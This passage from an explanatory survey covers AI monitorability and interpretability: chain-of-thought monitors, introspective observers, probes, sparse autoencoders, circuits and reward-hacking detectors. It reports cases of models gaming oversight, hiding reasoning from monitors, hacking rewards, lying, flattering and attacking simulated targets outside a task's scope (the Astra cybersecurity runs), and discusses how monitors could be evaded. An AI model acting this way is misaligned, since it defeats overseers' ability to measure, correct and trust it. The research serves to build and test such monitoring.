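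Evidence from Astra suggests that this rule is not enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet its monitorability fell. Astra's control over its own reasoning also increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is still investigating the causes. It has found that this control rises with the ability to do without written reasoning, and it is quite confident that architectural changes are not responsible.

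Some researchers want to train models for monitorability. *Learning to Be Monitored* develops three post-training methods that aim to make the influence of a planted change easier to detect in a model's reasoning, and OpenAI is looking into training that encourages monitorability without rewarding concealment. But a reward for passing a monitorability test still rewards what the model writes, so the model may learn to disclose the kinds of influence that the test plants and leave out others.

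### Inferring motives from reasoning

After an incident, investigators want to know why a model acted that way, and its reasoning often seems to contain a motive. OpenAI tracks one kind, which it calls oversight gaming, where a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. A monitor reads the chain of thought and judges whether the behaviour followed from such reasoning. OpenAI notes that this judgement is "necessarily not causal". For example, a model may write that it is probably in a test and then behave well, but it might have behaved just as well without that thought.

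The UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty when it gave Astra hard, simulated cybersecurity tasks. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the scope of the task. In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. It may have attacked because it had concluded that the targets weren't real, in which case the result is weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems, or it may have attacked regardless of what it had concluded. The institute says it is unclear how much these thoughts influenced Astra's actions, and is running further experiments.

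Changing the instructions was more informative. The 60 attacks happened when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. The number dropped to 2 in 500 runs when the institute ruled out access more explicitly, so unclear instructions contributed to the behaviour. This isn't obvious from the reasoning, because in a subset of runs likely to lead to violations, Astra considered the scope every time and still often exceeded it.

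### Training a model to describe its own behaviour

Training does not reward a model for describing itself accurately in its chain of thought. Researchers can instead ask a model questions about its own behaviour, check the answers by running it, and train it to answer correctly. Barez and colleagues list this introspective approach as one of six research orientations in the field.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict how its answer would change if they removed a hint from a question. They obtained the correct explanations by running the original model with and without the hint. During training they also penalised changes in its ordinary answers:

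loss = −log p(correct explanation) + λ × (distance from the original behaviour)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Even with the penalty, training changed some of the model's answers, which left some of the explanations out of date. For example, the original model might answer A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. If the trained model had only memorised the explanations it was trained on, it would still report a switch from A to B.

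The trained model mostly reported its new behaviour. When the old and new explanations differed, its report matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements that might depend on whether a story was in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the reports fitted the original model better than the current one.

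The reports also reflected changes from other training. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions without explanations, and it then predicted the effect of removing a hint from those questions with 90.5% accuracy. A version without the nonsense training predicted these effects only at chance. When the researchers added ordinary chat data, or warm, empathetic dialogue that makes models more inclined to agree with users, the reports changed with the behaviour. This could help developers notice side effects of post-training without preparing new explanations each time.

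Guo and colleagues think the effect depends on the explanations staying close enough to the model's current behaviour during training. When they replaced some of the correct explanations with random wrong ones, the effect persisted at 70% agreement or more and disappeared at 60% or less. But explanations from a Llama model also worked, despite agreeing with Qwen's on only 53% of questions. A test with different learning rates also produced evidence against the hypothesis, so agreement is probably only one of several conditions.

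They also looked for a link between answers and explanations inside the model by copying activations from one question into another. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model uses some of the same activations to answer and to explain. The explanations still describe only how outputs depend on inputs, so the same explanations would be correct for networks B and C, which agree on every input but use different mechanisms. Each model in the study also learned to explain only one kind of influence.

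*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, to answer a much wider range of questions. The researchers added a third role to the usual user and assistant, an observer that answers questions about the assistant. The observer runs on the same weights as the assistant and can use the activations from the assistant's reply, but its training rewards only accuracy. It learned to predict features of the assistant's next reply, and to recognise hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, from the reply alone. Additional training kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

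The researchers then tested the observer on misbehaviour that its training had not covered, including flattery, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and falsely claiming to have run code. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
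| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant with the same training but no separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant with general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another, more capable model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.796 |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row suggests that sharing the assistant's weights helps, because the larger models had the same training but didn't share those weights, and they did worse. However, they also did worse than an outside model without that training, so poor training may explain part of the gap.

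As a side effect of the training, the score rose from 0.776 to 0.892 when the researchers questioned the retrained assistant directly. They don't yet know whether its behaviour became more transparent, its self-reports improved or its activations became easier to decode. An outside model that read only the transcripts improved much less, from 0.828 to 0.848, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

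It is too early to say whether the observer would work on a model like Astra. The study used one model with its reasoning turned off, so it couldn't compare the observer with chain-of-thought monitoring. The test for cheating on code had only 40 examples, and no test involved a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. When the observer reasoned before answering, its score dropped to 0.823, about the same as the outside model's 0.822. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to reward or punish the assistant, since that could teach it to evade the observer.

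It is also unclear whether the observer reads the assistant's internal state or has only learned to predict its behaviour well. Further questions and answers can't easily settle this, so the researchers suggest changing the internal state directly and checking whether the observer's reports change with it.

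## Reading and testing what happens inside a model

Anyone who holds a model's weights can record all of its activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, and each one outputs 4,096 numbers per token, or about 131,000 numbers per token across all layers. It is harder to find out which patterns in these numbers stand for something and whether the model uses them to produce its output.

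### Many concepts in few neurons

Neurons are the obvious place to start. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A neuron is one unit of the MLP, much like a relu in networks A and B, and outputs a single number. Some neurons have a recognisable function. Barez and colleagues describe early work in which researchers inspected language networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

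Many other neurons responded to several things that seemed unrelated. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that this would be useful because a network of 1,000 neurons with one concept each could represent at most 1,000 concepts, far fewer than it needs.

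Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs three concepts, say "dog", "tax" and "rain". It can place them 120 degrees apart in a plane:

dog = (1, 0), tax = (−0.5, 0.87), rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several concepts are active, their directions add together. Researchers can read a concept by multiplying the activation by that concept's direction, number by number, and adding the results.

| Active concepts | Activation | Reading for dog | Reading for tax | Reading for rain |
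|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| dog and tax | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A relu would turn the negative readings into 0. The remaining readings would be clear when one concept is active, weak when two are, and 0 when all three are. The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, about 3% of tokens have an active concept and only about 0.03% have more than one. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which can hold a huge number of directions almost at right angles to each other, so any two concepts can interfere far less than they do here.

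Both neurons in this example are polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. In a layer with two neurons and only two concepts, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the first neuron responds equally to both concepts, yet their directions are at right angles and don't interfere. The layer has enough room for both concepts, and the neurons are polysemantic only because their axes don't line up with the concepts' directions.

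### Probes

If researchers know which concept they want, they can train a probe to find its direction. To learn whether a layer represents that a text is in French, they record its activations h on a few thousand French and English sentences. They then fit a list of weights w and a number b so that

p(French) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out close to 1 on the French sentences and close to 0 on the others. The fitting uses the same kind of loss and gradient steps as ordinary training, but only w and b change. The model itself stays as it was. A cruder version needs no fitting. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a model with three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) across many contexts involving cats. That average defines a "cat" direction, and researchers can measure how far any new activation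 points along it.

Once trained, a probe takes almost no compute to run, so OpenAI can use probes as the first layer of its monitoring. But training one requires labelled examples, which are easy to get for French text. To train a probe for deception, researchers need cases in which they already know the model was deceiving people, and a probe trained on staged lies may miss other kinds of lies.

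A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. For example, a network might compute relu(x1) and relu(x2) and then output 1·relu(x1) + 0·relu(x2). If x2 is never negative, a probe on the hidden values can recover it perfectly, even though x2 has no effect on the output. Large models carry plenty of information from their inputs that plays no part in a given answer. Barez and colleagues note that work on probes between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, and that researchers still have to think carefully about what they can conclude from its presence.

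A flexible enough probe can also compute the property it is meant to detect. A probe with several layers, for example, might work out a sentence's grammar from the individual words even if the model never did. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If the probe does well on those too, it has enough capacity to memorise labels, so its success on the real ones is weak evidence that the model represents grammar.

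### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers often don't know in advance which concepts to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find them without labels. It rewrites an activation h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, typically one with many more features than h has numbers:

encoder: f = relu(W_enc·h + b_enc)

decoder: ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ · (sum of the values in f)

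The encoder computes how active each feature is. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each in proportion to its activity. Training minimizes the error in the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on feature activity. The penalty keeps most features at 0 on most tokens; without it, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features to rebuild each activation. People or another language model then label each feature based on the texts on which it is most active.

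The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate how strongly a concept is present. Suppose the autoencoder has found the right direction for a concept with strength 1. If it gives the feature the value a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the feature comes out at 0.95 even in this best case. Several later designs try to avoid this.

Interference is harder to get rid of. In the example with three concepts, an autoencoder could learn exactly the right three directions and still fail. Its "dog" feature should be 1 whenever "dog" is active, whether or not "tax" or "rain" is active too, so the encoder for that feature must not respond to movement along "tax" or "rain". But those two directions span the whole plane, so an encoder that responds to neither can't respond to "dog" either, and no encoder of this form gets every case right.

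A label can also be narrower than what the feature responds to. One well-known feature seemed to stand for God. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who looked at such features more closely found that a "God" feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to religion. The texts that activate a feature most strongly may show only a small part of what it does.

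### Turning activations into words

Other tools translate activations into text without a dictionary. The simplest, the logit lens, takes the model's final step, which turns the top layer's activations into token probabilities, and applies it to a lower layer. This shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", "Paris" might become the most likely next word two thirds of the way up. Lower layers don't necessarily use the same format as the top one, so the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Patchscopes, another method that Barez and colleagues survey, insert an activation into a different prompt and have the model put it into words.

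Researchers can also train a model to answer questions about activations. They feed it an activation in place of a word, along with a question such as "Is this person lying?", and train it on cases where they know the answer. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models, which they call oracles, on a wide mix of tasks and then tested them on quite different ones. In one test, another model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle had to name the word from that model's activations. On all four main test tasks, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that also used activations.

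An oracle's answer is easy to read but harder to check than a probe's number, whose error rate a user can measure. The oracle writes a fluent sentence whether or not the activation contains the information, and it may guess from the topic of the conversation. Results elsewhere have been mixed. Models of this kind did worse than an outside reader of transcripts in the observer study and failed to predict the § sign.

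All these tools describe activations. To find out whether the model relies on what they describe, researchers have to change something.

### Changing activations to see what happens

Steering adds a direction d to the activations while the model runs:

new h = h + α·d

The constant α sets the strength. If adding a "French" direction makes a model answer English questions in French, that direction can influence the language of the answer, but the model may not normally use it for this. Adding a large enough amount of almost any direction will change the output, and it may put the activations into a state that no real text produces. Researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of random directions of the same size, as Nadaf did when he removed patterns associated with reckless speakers.

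Ablation removes something and checks what breaks. For a direction d of length 1, the formula is

new h = h − (h·d)·d

If removing part of a model stops it from doing a task, that part was probably necessary for the task. Superposition makes this inference less reliable. In the plane with three concepts, suppose an activation has only "tax" active. Removing the "dog" direction changes the activation from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), and the reading for "tax" drops from 1 to 0.75. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model needs "dog" to represent "tax", when the reading dropped only because the two directions overlap.

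Activation patching avoids unnatural values by taking them from a real run. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run the model on both, then run it on the Colosseum prompt again while copying in one set of activations from the Eiffel Tower run. The measure is usually the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome":

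share restored = (patched − Colosseum) / (Eiffel Tower − Colosseum)

If the difference is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum and 2 after the patch, the copied activations restored 6/8, or 75%, of the gap. Researchers can repeat this for every layer and token to map where the information about the city is at each stage. The prompts have to be well matched. Patching finds only what differs between them, so it won't reveal the parts of the model that detect that the sentence asks for a place.

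### A circuit that picks the right name

Patching and ablation can identify single components. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. One of the best-studied examples is in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how it completes sentences like this one:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

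A simple rule gives the right answer, "Mary": find the two names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang's team worked backwards from the output and found 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together do something very close to this.

Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name appeared earlier. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads, carry this information to the end of the sentence, where name mover heads copy an earlier name. The information makes the name mover heads attend less to "John", so they mostly attend to "Mary" and raise its score.

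To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences. In the full model, the score for "Mary" was on average 3.56 higher than the score for "John". With only the circuit working normally, the difference was 3.10, or 87% of the original. These differences correspond to odds in favour of the right name of about 35 to 1 for the full model and 22 to 1 for the circuit.

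That is a good result for a hand-built explanation, but 87% is an average, so it doesn't show which sentences account for the missing 13%. Replacing the other heads in a different way can also change the percentage. The circuit covers only one narrow kind of sentence, and finding it took a team of researchers a lot of work.

Ablation alone can make an important component look as if it hardly matters. When the team disabled the name mover heads, the difference between the scores fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little until then took over their function.

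Attribution graphs automate part of this work. For a single prompt, they show which internal features contributed to which others and finally to the output. One way to estimate a contribution is to multiply the activation of the earlier unit by the gradient of the later one. This is fast because one pass through the network gives all the gradients, but it is an approximation. For the unit relu(x − 1) at x = 3, the gradient is 1, so the estimated contribution of x is 3, but setting x to 0 lowers the output by only 2, from 2 to 0.

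In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph of the model's computation ran from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is about as good as evidence for an intermediate step gets, because the graph predicted the effect of the change before the researchers made it.

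They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Its graphs describe a replacement network built from learned features, which only approximates the original, so the researchers have to repeat important tests in the real model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid the replacement network by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons. They report that these circuits are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features, which is surprising if most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

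### Detecting reward hacking from activations

A monitor can be useful even if no one has traced the full circuit behind a behavior. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) combines sparse autoencoders with probes to detect reward hacking while a model generates text.

The researchers used three models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each, they trained several adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. The control adapter learned from ordinary instructions. The hacking adapter learned from School of Reward Hacks, a collection of answers that exploit the scoring method, for instance by stuffing in keywords. Four more adapters learned from mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking data.

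The monitor learned only from the 0% and 100% adapters. In each of the model's last four layers, a sparse autoencoder turned the activations into features, and a probe used a compressed version of these features to estimate whether they came from the hacking adapter. The monitor averaged the estimates over all tokens and the four layers, and flagged the answer if the average was 0.5 or higher.

Wilhelm and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which read the answers and judged whether each one gamed the scoring. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that the judge also called hacks) and recall (the share of the judge's hacks that the monitor flagged):

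F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Share of hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (used to train the monitor) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (used to train the monitor) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor scored between 0.760 and 0.946 on adapters not used in its training. This is encouraging because a company that fine-tunes a model many times can't train a new monitor for each version. The monitor's average estimate rose with the share of hacking data, although in Qwen it levelled off at the higher shares.

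However, F1 can overstate how well a monitor works when hacks are common. If the judge labels 80% of answers as hacks, a monitor that flags every answer has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.89. The scores for the heavily mixed adapters are hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge found a hack.

The comparison also can't show that the monitor is better than the judge, GPT-4o, because the judge's verdicts are used as the correct answers. When the two disagree, the monitor is marked wrong, even if it detected a real hack that GPT-4o missed. Wilhelm and colleagues write that activations can often reveal hacking when the output still looks harmless. Testing this claim would require cases where someone knows, without relying on the judge, whether the model was hacking.

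The probes also may not be detecting hacking itself. They were trained on labels that identified which adapter had produced the text, so any consistent difference between the adapters, such as how often they used certain phrases, would have helped the probes predict the labels. Their agreement with GPT-4o suggests that they detect something related to hacking, but it could still be something that only correlates with it.

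The monitor's main practical attraction is speed, since it produces an estimate for each token as the model writes it. When the models reasoned before answering, the signal started high and faded in Llama but grew towards the end in Qwen, so a monitor that stopped a run on early evidence would suit Llama better. But the version that produced these F1 scores averaged its estimates over the complete answer, so its result came no earlier than that of a judge that reads the output. In reasoning mode, the average covers only the reasoning, so it is ready before the final answer.

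Reasoning also raised the estimates in some of the lightly contaminated models (5% or 10% hacking data), but not in the control models. Wilhelm and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and doesn't mean reasoning is unsafe in itself.

### Why dictionaries disagree

The monitor depends on features from sparse autoencoders, and Wilhelm and colleagues list the stability of those features among the monitor's limitations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds.

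The loss is low for dictionaries that reconstruct a model's activations with little feature activity, and many dictionaries can do this about equally well. Two searches may therefore find different features, though they ought to find the same ones if the features were the model's own units.

The sparsity penalty can even lead a dictionary to learn the wrong features. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, at right angles, and a red square produces an activation of 1 along "red" and 1 along "square". The penalty is 2λ for a dictionary with both features but only 1.41λ for one with a single "red square" feature, because the combined activation has a length of √2. If the dictionary has room for every combination, the penalty favours features like "red square" and "blue circle", even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

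Barez and colleagues list further failures. Some features never activate, and others are near duplicates. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some cases because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because a "snake" feature already carries that information. Someone using the general feature to find words beginning with S would miss "snake" without any warning.

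Researchers have found that the usual summary scores often don't show whether a dictionary has captured anything the network learned, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also score well.

A feature that appears with only one seed can still suggest a hypothesis, which researchers can test with ablation and steering. But if an auditor finds no feature for deception in one dictionary, a dictionary trained with another seed might contain one. Astral Codex Ten also reports that dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

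### The dispute over single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this effort had been a detour. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, had helped establish the view he now rejects when he and other researchers published the cat-and-car neuron in 2020. He writes that people misread the classic examples of polysemanticity, and that researchers can study most neurons directly without first training a dictionary.

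Cammarata thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and round shapes lower its activation. In a language example he gives, a neuron started out detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The mixture would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but each step follows from the last. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and thinks it explains most neurons that still look polysemantic. Another neuron, in a frontier model, responded to "pr" and to some encoded web addresses, which he decoded and found to contain "pr" words (quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*).

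The figures come from several different exercises:

| Model | What Cammarata assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | Preliminary audits of neuron "poles" | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related ones, 2–4% remain unexplained |
| InceptionV1 with a modernised architecture | The neurons in the last layer | 99–100% are easy to interpret |

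A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output. Neurons in many recent models can produce strongly negative values as well as positive ones, and Cammarata counts the two sides separately. A neuron with one meaning for positive values and an unrelated meaning for negative values would therefore count as two poles, each with one meaning.

The GPT-2 sample size comes from Hindustan Times. For a random sample of 500, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so sampling error is a minor concern. The definition of one meaning matters far more. Cammarata says the Qwen figure changes with the threshold for counting weak activations and with what one views as "one thing". When he looked more closely and considered only strong activations, he found that about 97% of neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures, but he describes those samples as relatively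 small.

The 2023 project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. thezvi points out that this figure isn't directly comparable to the 90%. The model is different, the explanations are better, and the standard has changed. The GPT-2 XL result is closer to a fair comparison because the model is the same, though the tools and the standard still differ.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that labels for neurons can provide a guarantee. Hindustan Times reports his argument that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with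 a representation of socks.

Network A illustrates the same point. One of its relus computes the sum of the inputs, and the other computes how far the sum exceeds 1. Both descriptions are clear, but neither shows that the network checks whether exactly one input is 1, because that depends on how the output combines the two relus.

Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. They anticipated part of Nanda's objection by looking at how each neuron works with others. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activity into modes with different functions. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. They concede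 that some neurons are polysemantic, and describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

They also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every pass through the model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. So the strong activations, which are also the ones people can describe best, account for most of what the neurons do. The 2.9% rise is still not negligible, because a small change in loss can correspond to a noticeable change in ability. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5's loss was only about 9% higher than GPT-4's, though comparing the two percentages is rough because they come from different texts and models.

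AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the team tested whether the descriptions predict its activity. Given a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because an incomplete description can pass it. For example, "Colorado" is enough to tell a page about Denver from random text. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activity token by token. When the researchers ablated the neuron and substituted the simulated values, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions also allowed the agents to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Because these tests measure prediction and causal effects, they are much better evidence than a person's judgement that a neuron seems to have one meaning.

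Some earlier evidence fits Cammarata's view less well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, the model at the centre of his argument, and found curve detectors that were not apparent in any single neuron and that filled gaps in the known set. Cammarata attributes the model's confusing neurons to architectural problems that made its later layers overflow, but this doesn't obviously explain features hidden in the early layers. Arora and colleagues' result does support him, and they reached it independently with different methods.

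It is also unclear how widely the findings apply. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models whose architectures are not public.

If the Qwen3-32B estimate holds for the whole model, which has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, the 2–4% that nobody understands would come to roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. Cammarata expects that number to shrink, because every neuron people understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. He also thinks a broad concept such as deception will turn out to consist of many smaller mechanisms, which people will find more easily by mapping the whole network than by searching for deception directly.

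## Following how mechanisms form during training

Most work on neurons, features and circuits examines a model at one moment, usually after training. Developers who save checkpoints can repeat the measurements on each one to find out when a mechanism formed. Barez and colleagues cite an argument by Naomi Saphra, one of their co-authors, that people can fully understand a model's internals only in light of how they developed. Someone who studies only the final checkpoint may misjudge what a structure does or where it came from.

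### Induction heads

The best-known example is the induction head, the kind of attention head behind the "induction bump" that Hubinger described. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Quill" once and later mentions "Ada" again. An induction head raises the probability of "Quill", even if that name never appeared in the training data. It depends on a second head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it. The activations at "Quill" then record that the preceding token was "Ada".
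2. At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to positions where the preceding token was "Ada". It finds "Quill" and copies it to the output.

The second step needs the result of the first, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied when these heads form. They were interested in in-context learning, a model's ability to predict text better by using what came earlier in it, and they measured it like this:

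in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

If the losses were 2.6 and 3.0, the score would be −0.4. A more negative score means that the model benefits more from the extra 450 tokens. Subtracting one loss from the other removes much of the effect of the model's general competence.

Barez and colleagues report that the score changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Earlier checkpoints relied on how common each token was and did no better when the pattern had appeared before. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump.

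Something else could have changed in that window, so the timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement. Ablating the heads in the finished model wouldn't settle it either, because that shows only what the finished model depends on. Olsson and colleagues therefore made the circuit easier to form. They changed the attention computation to include the previous token's information automatically, so the model didn't have to learn the circuit's first step. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner, as expected if the circuit was what the models had been missing.

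This is strong evidence that limited access to the previous token had been restricting in-context learning. It is slightly weaker evidence about induction heads in particular, because the change would help any mechanism that uses the previous token.

In later controlled experiments, from 2024, many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produced the abrupt change. A 2025 study found that some induction heads later turn into a different kind of head that contributes more when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. In some small models trained on synthetic data, in-context learning emerged and then disappeared while the training loss was still falling, as the models came to rely on answers stored in their weights instead.

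Researchers have also checked whether such findings hold across models. Biderman and colleagues point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. A 2024 study led by Curt Tigges compared circuits across checkpoints and model sizes, and found that the general algorithm stays the same while the components that carry it out can change. Another group compared pretraining runs with different random seeds and found that abilities generally emerged at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially. A developer can therefore expect the next model to form induction heads, but will have to locate them again.

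### Progress measures

Some mechanisms form while the model's behaviour shows no sign of them. The clearest case is grokking, which researchers have studied in small networks trained on the wrap-around addition described earlier. These networks soon get nearly all their training sums right but remain close to chance on new ones. After a long plateau, their accuracy on new sums rises sharply.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a trained network of this kind uses circles to add, and used this finding to define progress measures, which are numbers calculated from a model's internals that change continuously as a mechanism forms. For example, researchers can delete everything in the network except the circles and compute the loss that remains. If this loss falls from one checkpoint to the next, the circles account for more of the network's performance.

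When Nanda and colleagues applied their measures to earlier checkpoints, they found that the circle mechanism had been growing throughout the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped once this general mechanism was complete and the memorised answers were disappearing.

According to a later account, the network ends up using the general mechanism because training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours whichever mechanism can produce the right answers with smaller ones. Memorising requires larger weights with every additional sum, while the general mechanism needs weights of about the same size for any number of sums. The account predicted that a network that had already generalised would return to memorising if training continued on a small enough set of sums, and experiments confirmed this.

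Researchers usually have to train a model to the end and understand the finished mechanism before they can define a progress measure for earlier checkpoints. The measure may then help with similar runs later, but it can't reveal an ability that nobody has analysed yet.

Grokking experiments also differ from language model pretraining in the size of the dataset, the number of passes over it and the amount of weight decay. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that their quantitative results carry over. But similar patterns do appear in language models. Models trained to fill in missing words developed attention heads that follow grammatical relations before their scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing this structure delayed the improvement. Circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, just before models' factual knowledge improved rapidly.

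### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, doesn't require researchers to understand a mechanism first. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained model's loss. As ε shrinks towards 0,

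V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant, λ is the LLC, and the formula leaves out a logarithmic factor. Some tiny examples show what λ counts:

| Loss near the trained weights | Settings with a loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | An interval of length 2·ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | An interval of length 2·ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| (u + v)² | A strip with a width proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| 0 for every w | Every setting | 0 |

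Each direction in which the loss rises like w² adds 1/2 to the coefficient λ. A direction in which the loss is flatter near the minimum adds less, and one in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing. The third model has two weights but a coefficient of 1/2, because raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves its loss unchanged. If the data fully determined all d weights of a model, λ would be d/2.

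Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a space with billions of dimensions. Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed an estimator that instead samples weight settings w near the trained weights w*:

estimated λ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

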